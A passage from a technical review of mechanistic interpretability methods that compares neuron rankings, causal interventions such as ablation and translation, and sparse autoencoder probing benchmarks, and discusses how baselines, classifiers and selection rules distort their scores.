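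A score computed on a sample also has sampling error. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) derives bounds for scores that treat a neuron as on or off. It relies on experiments for AUROC, correlation and other scores that use graded activations, because exact formulas for these are hard to derive.

### From a neuron to its best description

So far, the search has started from a concept, but we can also start from a neuron and look for the description that fits it best. *Compositional explanations*, which Mu and Andreas introduced in 2020, do this by combining concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT. For an image network, the method compares the places where a neuron fires with the places where people have labelled objects, colours and other concepts. The best description is the formula with the highest IoU.

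This search is difficult because 1,198 concepts can be combined into about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts. At five milliseconds each, testing them all for one neuron would take almost two and a half years. Earlier studies therefore used beam search, which keeps only a few of the best formulas at each length and extends those. Like greedy neuron selection, beam search can't return to an option it has discarded.

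La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that proves its answer optimal. They presented the work at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. The method avoids testing every formula by calculating limits on what each unfinished formula could achieve:

1. Divide the labelled pixels into those with one concept label and those with several.
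2. For pixels with one label, calculate exactly how many a combined formula would cover.
3. For pixels with several labels, calculate a range. If "dog" and "white" each cover two such pixels where the neuron fires, "dog OR white" covers between two and four of them.
4. Use these numbers to find the highest and lowest IoU that each unfinished formula could lead to.
5. Discard a formula if its highest possible IoU is below a value that another formula is guaranteed to reach. Extend the most promising remaining formula and repeat.

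On the dataset with 1,198 concepts, whose labels often overlap, the exact search took about 96 minutes per neuron in ResNet18, an image network. Ordinary beam search took about 99 minutes, and faster versions of it took about two minutes. With 847 concepts that never overlap, the exact search took 91 seconds because step 3 was unnecessary.

Beam search gave a different answer from the exact search for 9% of neurons in ResNet18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet161. In their conference slides, La Rosa and Gilpin add a fourth network, EfficientViT, with 26%. Some of these beam-search answers have the same IoU as the exact answer and differ only in how the concepts are connected, although La Rosa and Gilpin call them all suboptimal. In DenseNet161, this was true of 27% of the differing answers, so beam search scored below the optimum for about 28% of neurons.

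Where beam search and the exact search disagreed, the exact search raised the average IoU only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet18, 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet161. But the formula's meaning could change considerably. For one neuron, beam search gave "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036. The exact search gave "(white AND table) OR sink", with an IoU of 0.040, so the sink no longer has to be white.

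Ties in IoU can also change how people understand a neuron. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has no such pictures. The exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which doesn't suggest this. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second formula for good reason, but it can't be better because it was proved optimal, since both formulas have the same IoU.

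An optimal description can still fit badly. An IoU of 0.077 corresponds to an F1 of 0.14, and La Rosa and Gilpin treat neurons with an IoU below 0.04 as uninterpretable. The low values are partly due to the threshold, which counts a neuron as firing only on its highest 0.5% of activations, so a concept that covers many more pixels than that can't reach a high IoU. The description is also guaranteed to be optimal only among formulas of the permitted length and form that use concepts labeled in the dataset.

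La Rosa and Gilpin tested only image networks. They warn that when few or no items have just one label, as in an earlier study of a language task, the limits in step 3 are too loose to discard many formulas, so the search can become much slower.

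## Does the model use the neurons that a ranking puts first?

A neuron can predict a concept perfectly without affecting the model's output. Suppose an MLP neuron is active only on past-tense verbs, but the matrix after it multiplies its activation by zero. The neuron *encodes* tense, because a probe can read tense from it, but the model doesn't *use* the neuron, because changing its activation leaves the output the same. Antverg and Belinkov applied this distinction to neuron rankings after researchers had drawn it for whole activation vectors.

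### Altering neurons instead of reading them

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information in a ranking's top *k* neurons by changing those neurons' activations, running the rest of the model as usual, and comparing the new output with the original. The test doesn't use a probe, so a strong classifier can't make a weak ranking look good.

Antverg and Belinkov altered neurons at layer 2, 7 or 12 of M-BERT, using sentences in English, Spanish and French. In each sentence, they altered the neurons for every word that had the attribute in question. All the words stayed visible to the model, so its normal output for each word was that same word.

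They tried two ways of changing a neuron. *Ablation* sets its activation to zero. *Translation*, in the geometric sense of the word, shifts the activation in the direction of another label's average:

*h*ⱼ′ = *h*ⱼ + αⱼ(*q*ⱼ(*z*′) − *q*ⱼ(*z*))

Here *q*ⱼ(*z*) is neuron *j*'s average activation on words with the current label *z*, such as present tense, and *z*′ is the label to produce, such as past tense. The coefficient αⱼ equals β for the first neuron in the ranking and falls to 0 for the last. A higher β changed more words in the intended way but also caused more unrelated errors. Antverg and Belinkov chose β = 8.

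This is a very large step. Suppose the first neuron in the ranking averages 0 on present-tense verbs and 2 on past-tense verbs, with a standard deviation of 1. If its activation on a present-tense verb is 0.3, translation raises it to 0.3 + 8 × 2 = 16.3, far above the neuron's normal range.

The error rate is the share of words that the altered model no longer returns correctly. A high error rate shows that the model used the altered neurons, but not that it used them for tense. The second score therefore counts only changes with the "correct lemma, wrong value", where a lemma is the dictionary form of a word. For an intervention on tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts. Changing it to "prepared" doesn't count because the lemma is different, and changing it to "make" doesn't count because the verb is still in the present tense. The gap between the two scores shows how much the intervention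 damaged besides the attribute.

### What happened to BERT's output

In most cases, Antverg and Belinkov could ablate (set to zero) about 400 of the 768 neurons at layer 2, or 200 to 300 at the later layers, without raising the error rate. When errors appeared, the model mostly returned common words such as "and" and "if", and later meaningless punctuation. The choice of ranking made no clear difference, and in some cases ablating neurons from the bottom of a ranking gave better results than ablating them from the top.

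Translation worked much better than ablation. For Spanish gender at layer 2, translating the top 50 neurons by mean difference changed 37% of words while keeping the correct lemma, with an error rate of 49%. Ablating the same neurons gave 0% and 1%. With translation, the order of the neurons also mattered. All three rankings beat a random order, and the reversed rankings had no effect on the output.

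Ablation may have failed partly because it sets a neuron to zero rather than to its value for the other gender. If a neuron averages −1 on masculine nouns and +1 on feminine ones, zero is halfway between them, and the model can still get the gender from other neurons. Translation moves all 50 neurons towards their values for the other gender at once.

To compare the rankings, Antverg and Belinkov increased *k* until the share of correct-lemma changes levelled off. The table gives that share, with the number of neurons at that point in brackets. Each entry is an average over 24 cases (eight combinations of language and attribute, at three layers each).

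| Model | Mean difference | Linear | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-BERT | 25% (59) | 21% (93) | 16% (91) |
| XLM-R | 20% (51) | 20% (79) | 9% (90) |
| Three single-language models | 36% (33) | 36% (51) | 32% (52) |

In M-BERT, mean difference had the highest share in 19 of the 24 cases and the linear ranking in the other five. The Gaussian ranking was last or joint last in 22. In XLM-R, mean difference led in 11 cases, the linear ranking led in eight, and the two tied in five. The Gaussian ranking came last in every case.

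Antverg and Belinkov ran the single-language models to break this tie and report that mean difference was better in most of those experiments. It led in 13 of the 24 cases and needed fewer neurons, but its average share was no higher than the linear ranking's, mainly because it did badly on French tense.

This nearly reverses the order from the accuracy experiments, where the Gaussian method led on small sets and mean difference usually came third. Antverg and Belinkov see this as further evidence that the Gaussian method's accuracy came from its classifier rather than its ranking.

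### Does translation favour mean difference?

This test may be biased in a way that Antverg and Belinkov don't discuss. Translation moves each neuron in proportion to its mean difference, and the winning method ranks neurons by that same quantity. The following argument is based on the formula, not on a published finding.

For a concept with two labels, the total distance that translation moves the top *k* neurons is

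Σ αⱼ |*q*ⱼ(*z*′) − *q*ⱼ(*z*)|

The coefficients decrease down the ranking, so the sum is largest when the neurons are ordered from largest to smallest mean difference. The mean difference method ranks them in this order, so no other ranking can move the activations further with the same number of neurons.

In the earlier three-neuron example, the unreliable neuron 1 had a mean difference of 10 and the reliable neuron 2 had a mean difference of 2. With β = 8 and *k* = 1, the intervention changes neuron 1 by 80 under the mean-difference ranking and neuron 2 by 16 under the F-statistic ranking. If the first change affects the output more, this may be because it is five times larger.

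Two results in M-BERT fit this explanation. The mean-difference ranking reached its highest share with fewer neurons than the other rankings, and its error rate was significantly higher. Many of its errors were unrelated to the attribute. The failure of its reversed ranking is also less informative than it looks, because translation barely changes the neurons with the smallest mean differences.

The same bias could have hurt the Gaussian ranking. The earlier neuron, whose activation is near either −3 or +3 on past-tense verbs, has no mean difference, so translation doesn't change its activation. The Gaussian method may rank such a neuron highly, but this test can't show whether the model uses it. The linear ranking usually shares more top neurons with mean difference, so the bias probably affects it less.

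Still, step size can't explain all of the results. A large change in a neuron has no effect if later layers don't use that neuron. For English tense, the linear ranking beat mean difference at every layer of M-BERT, XLM-R and the English model, despite its smaller steps. A fairer test would move the activations the same total distance for every ranking, or replace them with values from real words that have the other label.

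### Why deleting one neuron may change little

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues ablated some of the neurons they had found with 1-sparse probes. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, setting a single French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, by 8% on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

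The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, and the effect of the ablation was 40 times smaller. The French neurons in both models might score as excellent detectors on a probe, but the larger model depends on its neuron much less. The ablations barely affected other kinds of text, which we would expect whatever the neuron does in French, because ablating a neuron that is already near zero on English text can't change much there.

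Neurons for facts about people gave a clearer negative result. Gurnee and colleagues asked the models to classify people by gender, occupation or whether they were alive, with a few examples in the prompt, and ablated single neurons. The ablations had very little effect. They suggest that an earlier layer may already have computed the fact, so that the neuron merely responds to it, or that other neurons may carry the same information.

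Ablating groups of neurons could help distinguish these explanations. If the neurons are substitutes for one another, removing all of them should damage the model's answers even though removing any one does not. If they only respond to a fact that later layers get from elsewhere, removing the whole group should also have little effect.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) provides direct evidence of substitutes in three newer models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. It uses two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a prompt that asked only for the main character.

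The replacement made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that a few neurons were usually enough. For the Lion King question, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B.

In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer, so a successful intervention on some neurons doesn't show that they are the only ones that could produce the effect. Such pairs of subsets were found in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a small preference for the correct answer, but in 4 of the 13 where the preference was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and larger preferences after looking at some of the data, so this pattern needs confirmation.

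Gurnee and colleagues also study a neuron's effect without deleting it, by multiplying its output weights by the matrix that turns the final activation vector into token scores. They found that neurons active on punctuation at the end of a sentence raise the scores of most capitalised tokens, such as "Finally", and lower those of most lowercase ones. The lowercase tokens with the largest increases included "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help the model write web addresses. The calculation covers only the direct path to the output, so it misses any effect through later layers.

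### Neurons that the model uses but that encode nothing

A large ablation effect can also be misleading. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B two-choice questions about capital cities, then selected 12 neurons by how much ablating them (setting them to zero) hurt the model. Ablating all 12 reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers by 27%, while ablating 12 random neurons barely changed it. The effect also held for rephrased and new questions.

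When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with values from *other* capital questions, the answers hardly changed. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically varied by only 0.12 between questions, so the model relied on a nearly constant signal. Setting the activations to zero removed that signal, which later layers normally receive whatever the question is. The zeroing results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the neurons hold information about capitals.

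A probe could extract little information about a particular capital from such neurons, even though a ranking by ablation puts them first. This is the opposite case from the neuron that encodes tense but has no effect. Replacing a neuron's activation with its value from another input avoids this particular mistake, because a neuron that is the same on every input barely changes.

Ablating the top neurons in a ranking for tense may also do great damage that has nothing to do with tense, especially if the ranking favours neurons with large activations. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) disabled 1% of the neurons in a middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when the neurons were random, but by at least 20% when they were the ones with the highest activations, even though those neurons were not selected for any concept.

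A control set of random neurons doesn't solve this, since most random neurons have ordinary activations. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), which studies how audio-language models judge cognitive impairment, adds a stricter control. It draws 20 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set, and 20 more whose neurons are also active about as often and as strongly as the selected ones. According to the paper, when there are only two possible answers, any set of neurons that shifts the decision will look specific to one of them.

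### Which activations matter?

Ranking methods that use only a neuron's strongest activations, such as intersection over union with a high threshold, may miss most of what the neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set each neuron to zero in turn and recorded how much this changed the model's accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 images. They then sorted the images by the neuron's activation and calculated how much of the total effect came from the images with the highest activations.

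| Images with the strongest activations | Share of effect, all layers | First layer | Last group of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10% | 3% | 14% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 12% | 39% |
| Top 50% | 77% | 55% | 85% |

The strongest activations matter more than average, since the top 0.2% of images account for 1.5% of the effect. But nearly 70% of the effect comes from images outside the top 10%. One neuron in the last group of layers activated most on snow and skiing and less on dog-like animals, so someone who looked only at the top images would miss the dogs. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe each neuron by a weighted sum of concepts fitted to all its activations.

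Their measure adds up the size of every change, whether it helps or harms the classification. Many tiny changes on unrelated images could therefore make up a substantial part of the total, even if the neuron has no useful role there. The result also may not apply to language neurons that are inactive on most inputs, because setting an activation to zero has no effect if it is already zero.

### Choosing neurons by their effect in current models

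If probes can select neurons that the model doesn't use, an alternative is to rank neurons by their causal effect. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* tested both approaches on five Qwen and Gemma models. The prompts contained a website's domain name and IP address, and the model had to copy one of them. The study first identified attention heads that mattered for this task. It then ranked the neurons in those heads (the coordinates of each head's output) by how much ablating each one reduced the probability of the correct answer.

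This causal ranking usually differed from the information-gain ranking, and its top neuron was not always a good detector. In Qwen3-8B, the neuron with the largest effect had an AUROC of only 0.665 for recognising the task, compared with an average of 0.633 for random neurons from the same head and 1.000 for the whole head. A neuron can help the model copy the answer without distinguishing these questions from others.

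A neuron that passes both tests may still be unreliable. In Qwen3.5-4B, the causal and information-gain rankings agreed on the top neuron, and its AUROC was 1.000. With the same classifier, the neuron's AUROC dropped to 0.535, barely better than guessing, on a new set of 500 records from a different source and 500 trivia questions. A detector that used all nine selected heads stayed at 1.000. In three of the other models, the top causal neuron scored below 0.5 on the new data.

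Causal rankings also have a familiar weakness if they score each part of the model alone. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared methods for finding which connections between components matter for a task. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. The benchmark's error score is 0 if the selected connections reproduce the full model's behaviour at every selection size tested.

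In GPT-2 Small, measuring the exact effect of each connection gave a score of 0.02 (lower is better). In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the same method scored 0.49, while random connections scored 0.72 and a method that estimates the effects from gradients scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the exact method may have done worse in Qwen because it is slower and so was run on fewer examples. The effect of removing each connection alone also may not predict the effect of removing many together.

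A separate part of the benchmark tests neurons directly, using facts about cities. A method has to find the neurons that hold one attribute, such as the continent. The test then replaces their activations with those from a prompt about another city. When the model completes "Paris is on the continent of", the answer should change to the other city's continent, but its answers about Paris's country or language should stay the same. The score is the share of cases with the correct outcome.

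Mueller and colleagues selected neurons by training a mask on such replacements to learn which coordinates to swap. The scores in the table are averages over layers and over three attributes: continent, country and language.

| What the test replaces | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | 47% | 49% |
| Neurons selected by a mask | 58% | 60% |
| Learned directions that mix neurons | 65% | 65% |

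Replacing the whole vector worked poorly because it changed all the attributes at once. Replacing only selected neurons was more precise, even though these neurons are coordinates of the vector passed between layers, and the architecture gives no special meaning to single coordinates of that vector. Replacing directions that mix neurons worked better still, so part of the information the model uses doesn't align with individual neurons.

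*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. Methods that transformed the activations with nonlinear functions located attributes substantially better than earlier methods. Combining several methods helped to locate connections, as did discarding components whose effect on the model was unstable.

The benchmark's comparison doesn't include neurons chosen by a probe, so it can't show how much worse they do than neurons chosen by a mask. But anyone can submit a selection to its public leaderboard. Submitting the top neurons by mean difference, by linear weights and by the Gaussian method would compare those rankings on the same replacements, without the bias that translation may have introduced in 2021.

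## Does the problem go away when sparse autoencoder units replace neurons?

Many researchers now probe the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of neurons, but this still does not separate classification performance from ranking quality. With an SAE, a probe's score depends on the autoencoder as well as the ranking and the classifier.

An SAE is a second network that researchers train, without labels, on the activations of the model they study. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe the basic version, which turns an activation vector *h* into a longer vector *f* and then tries to rebuild *h* from it:

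*f* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*) and *ĥ* = *Df* + *c*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices *E* and *D* and the constants *b* and *c* to minimise

Σ (*h*ᵢ − *ĥ*ᵢ)² + λ Σ |*f*ⱼ|

The first sum is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, applied here to activations rather than weights, that pushes most entries of *f* to zero. Each entry of *f* is called a latent. A layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B outputs a vector of 2,304 coordinates, which Karvonen and colleagues re-expressed with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Researchers usually aim for 20 to 200 active latents per token. They hope each latent stands for one concept, even if the concepts share neurons. A *transcoder* is similar but uses sparse latents to predict an MLP block's output from its input.

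### Why researchers probe latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can do well on its training objective without learning meaningful latents. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent at a time could reconstruct every vector perfectly by giving each its own latent, but would reveal no structure. They therefore also measured how well latents predicted labelled concepts.

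SAEBench made this a standard test, with 35 yes-or-no tasks such as recognising a person's profession from a biography or the programming language of a file. For each task, the procedure is:

1. Run 4,000 training texts through the model and the SAE, and average each latent's activation over the tokens of a text.
2. Rank the latents by mean difference.
3. Keep the top *k*, where *k* is 1, 2 or 5.
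4. Train a logistic regression probe on these latents and report its accuracy on 1,000 held-out texts.

Sparse probing of SAE latents follows the same procedure as for neurons, so a low score has several possible explanations. Suppose half the texts have a concept. Latent 1 activates at 1 on all of these texts and 0 on the rest, so it is a perfect detector. Latent 2 activates at 10 on 30% of the texts with the concept and 5% of those without. The differences in mean activation between the two groups of texts are 1 for latent 1 and 2.5 for latent 2, so the procedure picks latent 2, and the 1-sparse probe scores 62.5%. An SAE that had never learned latent 1 would get the same score. With *k* = 2, the probe uses both latents and scores 100%.

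Other versions of the test use a different selection rule or classifier. For example, *A is for Absorption* selects latents by the weights of an L1 probe. As with neuron rankings, researchers can compare two SAEs only if they use the same selection rule and classifier for both.

### Does the score identify better autoencoders?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested the score on artificial activations built from 16,384 known feature directions. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, paired their latents with the true directions, and measured SAE quality by the average cosine similarity of the pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

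For single features common enough for the SAEs to learn, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the quality of the dictionary (the full set of latents) was 0.70 with one latent and 0.76 with four. For features too rare for SAEs of this size to learn, it was close to zero with one latent, as it should be. Probe accuracy therefore reflects dictionary quality.

With 16 latents, the correlation fell to 0.49. Accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although SAE quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A probe that combines 16 latents apparently makes up for many faults in the dictionary, much as a strong classifier makes up for badly chosen neurons.

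The score also penalizes latents too little for activating too often, because the probe learns its own threshold for each one. Chanin also used F1 to measure whether latents were active on the right inputs. Probe accuracy had a correlation with F1 of only 0.31 for one latent and −0.22 for 16.

Noise is a further problem on a real model. Chanin evaluated one SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times with different random seeds. From the variation, he calculated that two SAEs must differ by at least 0.035 in SAEBench's 1-latent accuracy before a single run of each can distinguish them reliably. For a newer version of the test, with 113 datasets and a cross-validated L1 probe, the threshold was 0.004. The original test also tended to reverse the order of four similar SAEs between *k* = 1 and *k* = 10, with a rank correlation of −0.4.

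### The baseline decides the verdict

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a newer version of the test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, comparing probes trained on latents with probes trained on the activations the latents come from. They used 113 datasets on topics such as facts, sentiment, grammar and news. They worked with Gemma-2-9B and replicated the core results on Llama-3.1-8B. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activation at the last token differed most between classes, then trained an L1-regularized logistic regression probe on them.

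The researchers compared SAE probes with five methods that use the ordinary activation vector: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC. They then added SAE probes to the candidates and checked whether the test AUROC of the chosen method improved. This imitates someone who has to choose a method without seeing the test data.

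With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, SAE probes won the validation round on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers had expected latents to help more under difficult conditions:

- **Scarce data.** They trained on as few as two examples.
- **Class imbalance.** They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- **Label noise.** They flipped up to half of the training labels.
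- **Distribution shift.** They tested on changed inputs, such as translated text or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, in eight datasets.

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes gave no average improvement in the first three conditions, and often generalised worse than logistic regression under distribution shift. Including several SAE probes among the candidates may have hurt their results, because each extra candidate raises the chance of picking a method that did well on the validation data by luck. But the best SAE probe also did worse than the best baseline when the researchers compared the two directly.

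A weaker baseline would have made SAE probes look better. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the same method on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of them, compared with 2.2% when the SAE probes also read only the last token. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also use the whole text, through a probe that learns which tokens to weight most.

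A probe on selected SAE latents can do worse than a probe on the full vector even when the selected latents are the right ones. The SAE computes its latents from that vector, so they can't contain information about the concept that the vector lacks, and the full-vector probe may use every coordinate. The result is evidence against using SAEs to build classifiers. To test latents as units of analysis, we need to compare them with other units at the same *k*.

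In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues report that all their SAEs clearly outperformed probes on *k* raw coordinates of the same layer, which scored 0.65. Chanin measured 0.722 with one latent from a published SAE for that layer. But raw coordinates are a weak baseline, because the vector passed between layers has no privileged basis. SAE probes also have more units to choose from at the same *k*, since the published SAE offers about 65,000 candidates for the single best unit and the raw vector offers 2,304.

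### Latents against MLP neurons

MLP neurons, which do form a privileged basis, are a stronger baseline. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) evaluated them with SAEBench. The table shows sparse-probing accuracy for a middle layer in each of two models.

| Units | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.846 | 0.879 |
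| Transcoder latents | 0.854 | not tested |
| MLP neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| MLP neurons, ten largest activations only | 0.768 | 0.832 |
| MLP neurons of a randomly initialised model | 0.798 | 0.837 |

The SAE's lead over neurons is 0.019 in one model and 0.003 in the other. The last row is more troubling for the benchmark, since an untrained network comes within 0.05 of the SAE in both models, presumably because its random weights still preserve information about which words a text contains. Chanin cites a similar 2026 result from Korznikov and colleagues, who found that baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on sparse probing.

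Setting all but the ten largest neuron activations to zero lowered the probing score below that of the random network but made the neurons easier to describe, so these are evidently different properties. Another SAEBench test measures how easily a unit can be described by having a language model describe it and then predict which texts activate it. On Gemma-2-2B, the score on this test rose from 0.710 to 0.772, close to the SAE's 0.782.

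In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski obtained a result more favourable to neurons. They used the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues and treated each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations, because the two signs respond to different inputs. The table gives the average AUROC for four of their nine model-transcoder pairs.

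| Model | 1 neuron | 1 latent | 16 neurons | 16 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 0.907 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 0.921 | 0.900 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.913 | 0.882 |

Neurons led in all nine pairs, although there were usually fewer of them to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has 18,432 neurons per layer after the split by sign, while its transcoder has about 131,000 latents. The size of the lead is less certain than its direction, because another set of results in the same paper gives leads between 0.011 and 0.071 for a single unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski also chose the best layer for each dataset by *test* AUROC, which inflates the scores of both kinds of unit, especially the kind whose scores vary more by chance.

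The two comparisons used different layers, tasks and dictionaries, so they don't settle which kind of unit is better in general. They do show that the large advantage of sparse autoencoder units over raw coordinates nearly disappears, or reverses, when the baseline is MLP neurons.

Circuit research has gone through a similar correction. Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients, which averages gradients between two inputs, to find the units that control subject-verb agreement. They needed somewhat more MLP neurons than SAE latents to reproduce the behaviour. They then switched to RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations when calculating each unit's effect. With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and the gap between neurons and SAE latents closed. In this case, neurons had looked worse partly because of the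 method used to select them.

### Did the probe find the right latent?

A latent can score very well and still represent something narrower than the label. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of the test sentences, its AUROC was 0.64 because it did not activate on the French phrase. Testing only in English could not show whether the latent represented the idea of a living room or just the English words for it.

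Other latents responded to spurious patterns in the data. One separated human from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82 but was mostly active on full stops. In that dataset, AI text more often ended in a full stop and human text in a space. The latent's description helped the researchers find this flaw, but they also found it by checking which tokens most activated a logistic regression probe on the full vector.

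Wrong labels can also cause a latent's correct answers to be counted as mistakes. A latent that responds to ungrammatical sentences had an AUROC of only 0.76 on CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, they rejected 25% of the published labels. On those disputed sentences, the single latent agreed with the vote most often, followed by a probe on 128 latents and then logistic regression on the full vector. The vote is itself fallible, but the single latent had apparently learned less of the label noise.

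Shabalin and Piotrowski provide the clearest test of whether a high score identifies the right unit. They built datasets for 1,500 word pairs such as "social security", with the same kind of difficult negative examples as Gurnee and colleagues. For each pair, they took the best single unit from the first six layers and looked at the passage in a large text collection that activated it most.

In Gemma 3 4B, the passage that most strongly activated the unit contained the word pair for 75.6% of the transcoder latents and none of the neurons. Yet probes on one neuron reached an average AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer, and probes on eight neurons reached 0.98 to 0.99. For these narrow concepts, latents were clearly the better units, by a much wider margin than the probe scores indicated.

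The problem also appears with transcoder latents. Probes on two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B had similar AUROCs, but the chosen latent's top passage contained the word pair in 21.7% of cases for one transcoder and 2.6% for the other. The better one used Matryoshka training, which also requires smaller portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that sparse probing is not the right way to find out which concepts a transcoder represents.

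Their other results also give some support to latents. When a language model saw only examples of each unit's strongest activations, it could tell neurons apart about as well as it could latents, but it did worse with neurons than with latents when the examples covered the whole range of activation. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active, while the transcoder had latents that combined two to four neurons and responded more specifically to red.

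SAEs produce incomplete detectors in their own way, through *feature absorption*. Any text that mentions red also mentions a colour, so activating both a "red" latent and a "colour" latent is redundant. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a "colour" latent that does not activate on red. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that might be active on 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5%. If it had no false alarms, its F1 would still be 0.97, so the gap would barely affect the probe score. On SAEBench's absorption test, where higher scores mean more absorption, Ye and colleagues measured 0.087 for the Gemma-2-2B SAE and 0.000 for the model's MLP neurons.

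There may also be no single right latent for a concept. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that latents in a large SAE often decompose into combinations of latents from a smaller one, and that the larger SAE also has latents for information the smaller one misses. The best latent for a concept therefore depends on the SAE's size, and they suggest choosing a size to suit the task.

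The latents that training produces can also depend on the random starting point. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in that starting point, each with about 260,000 latents. Only about 20,000 latents in one had a close match in the other, and more than half of these were near-copies of individual MLP neurons. With a different activation function and training procedure, about 67,000 latents recurred, most of them unrelated to any single neuron. Because latents can change between training runs, unlike the neurons of a fixed model, a researcher who names the top latent for a concept should check whether a second run produces it again.
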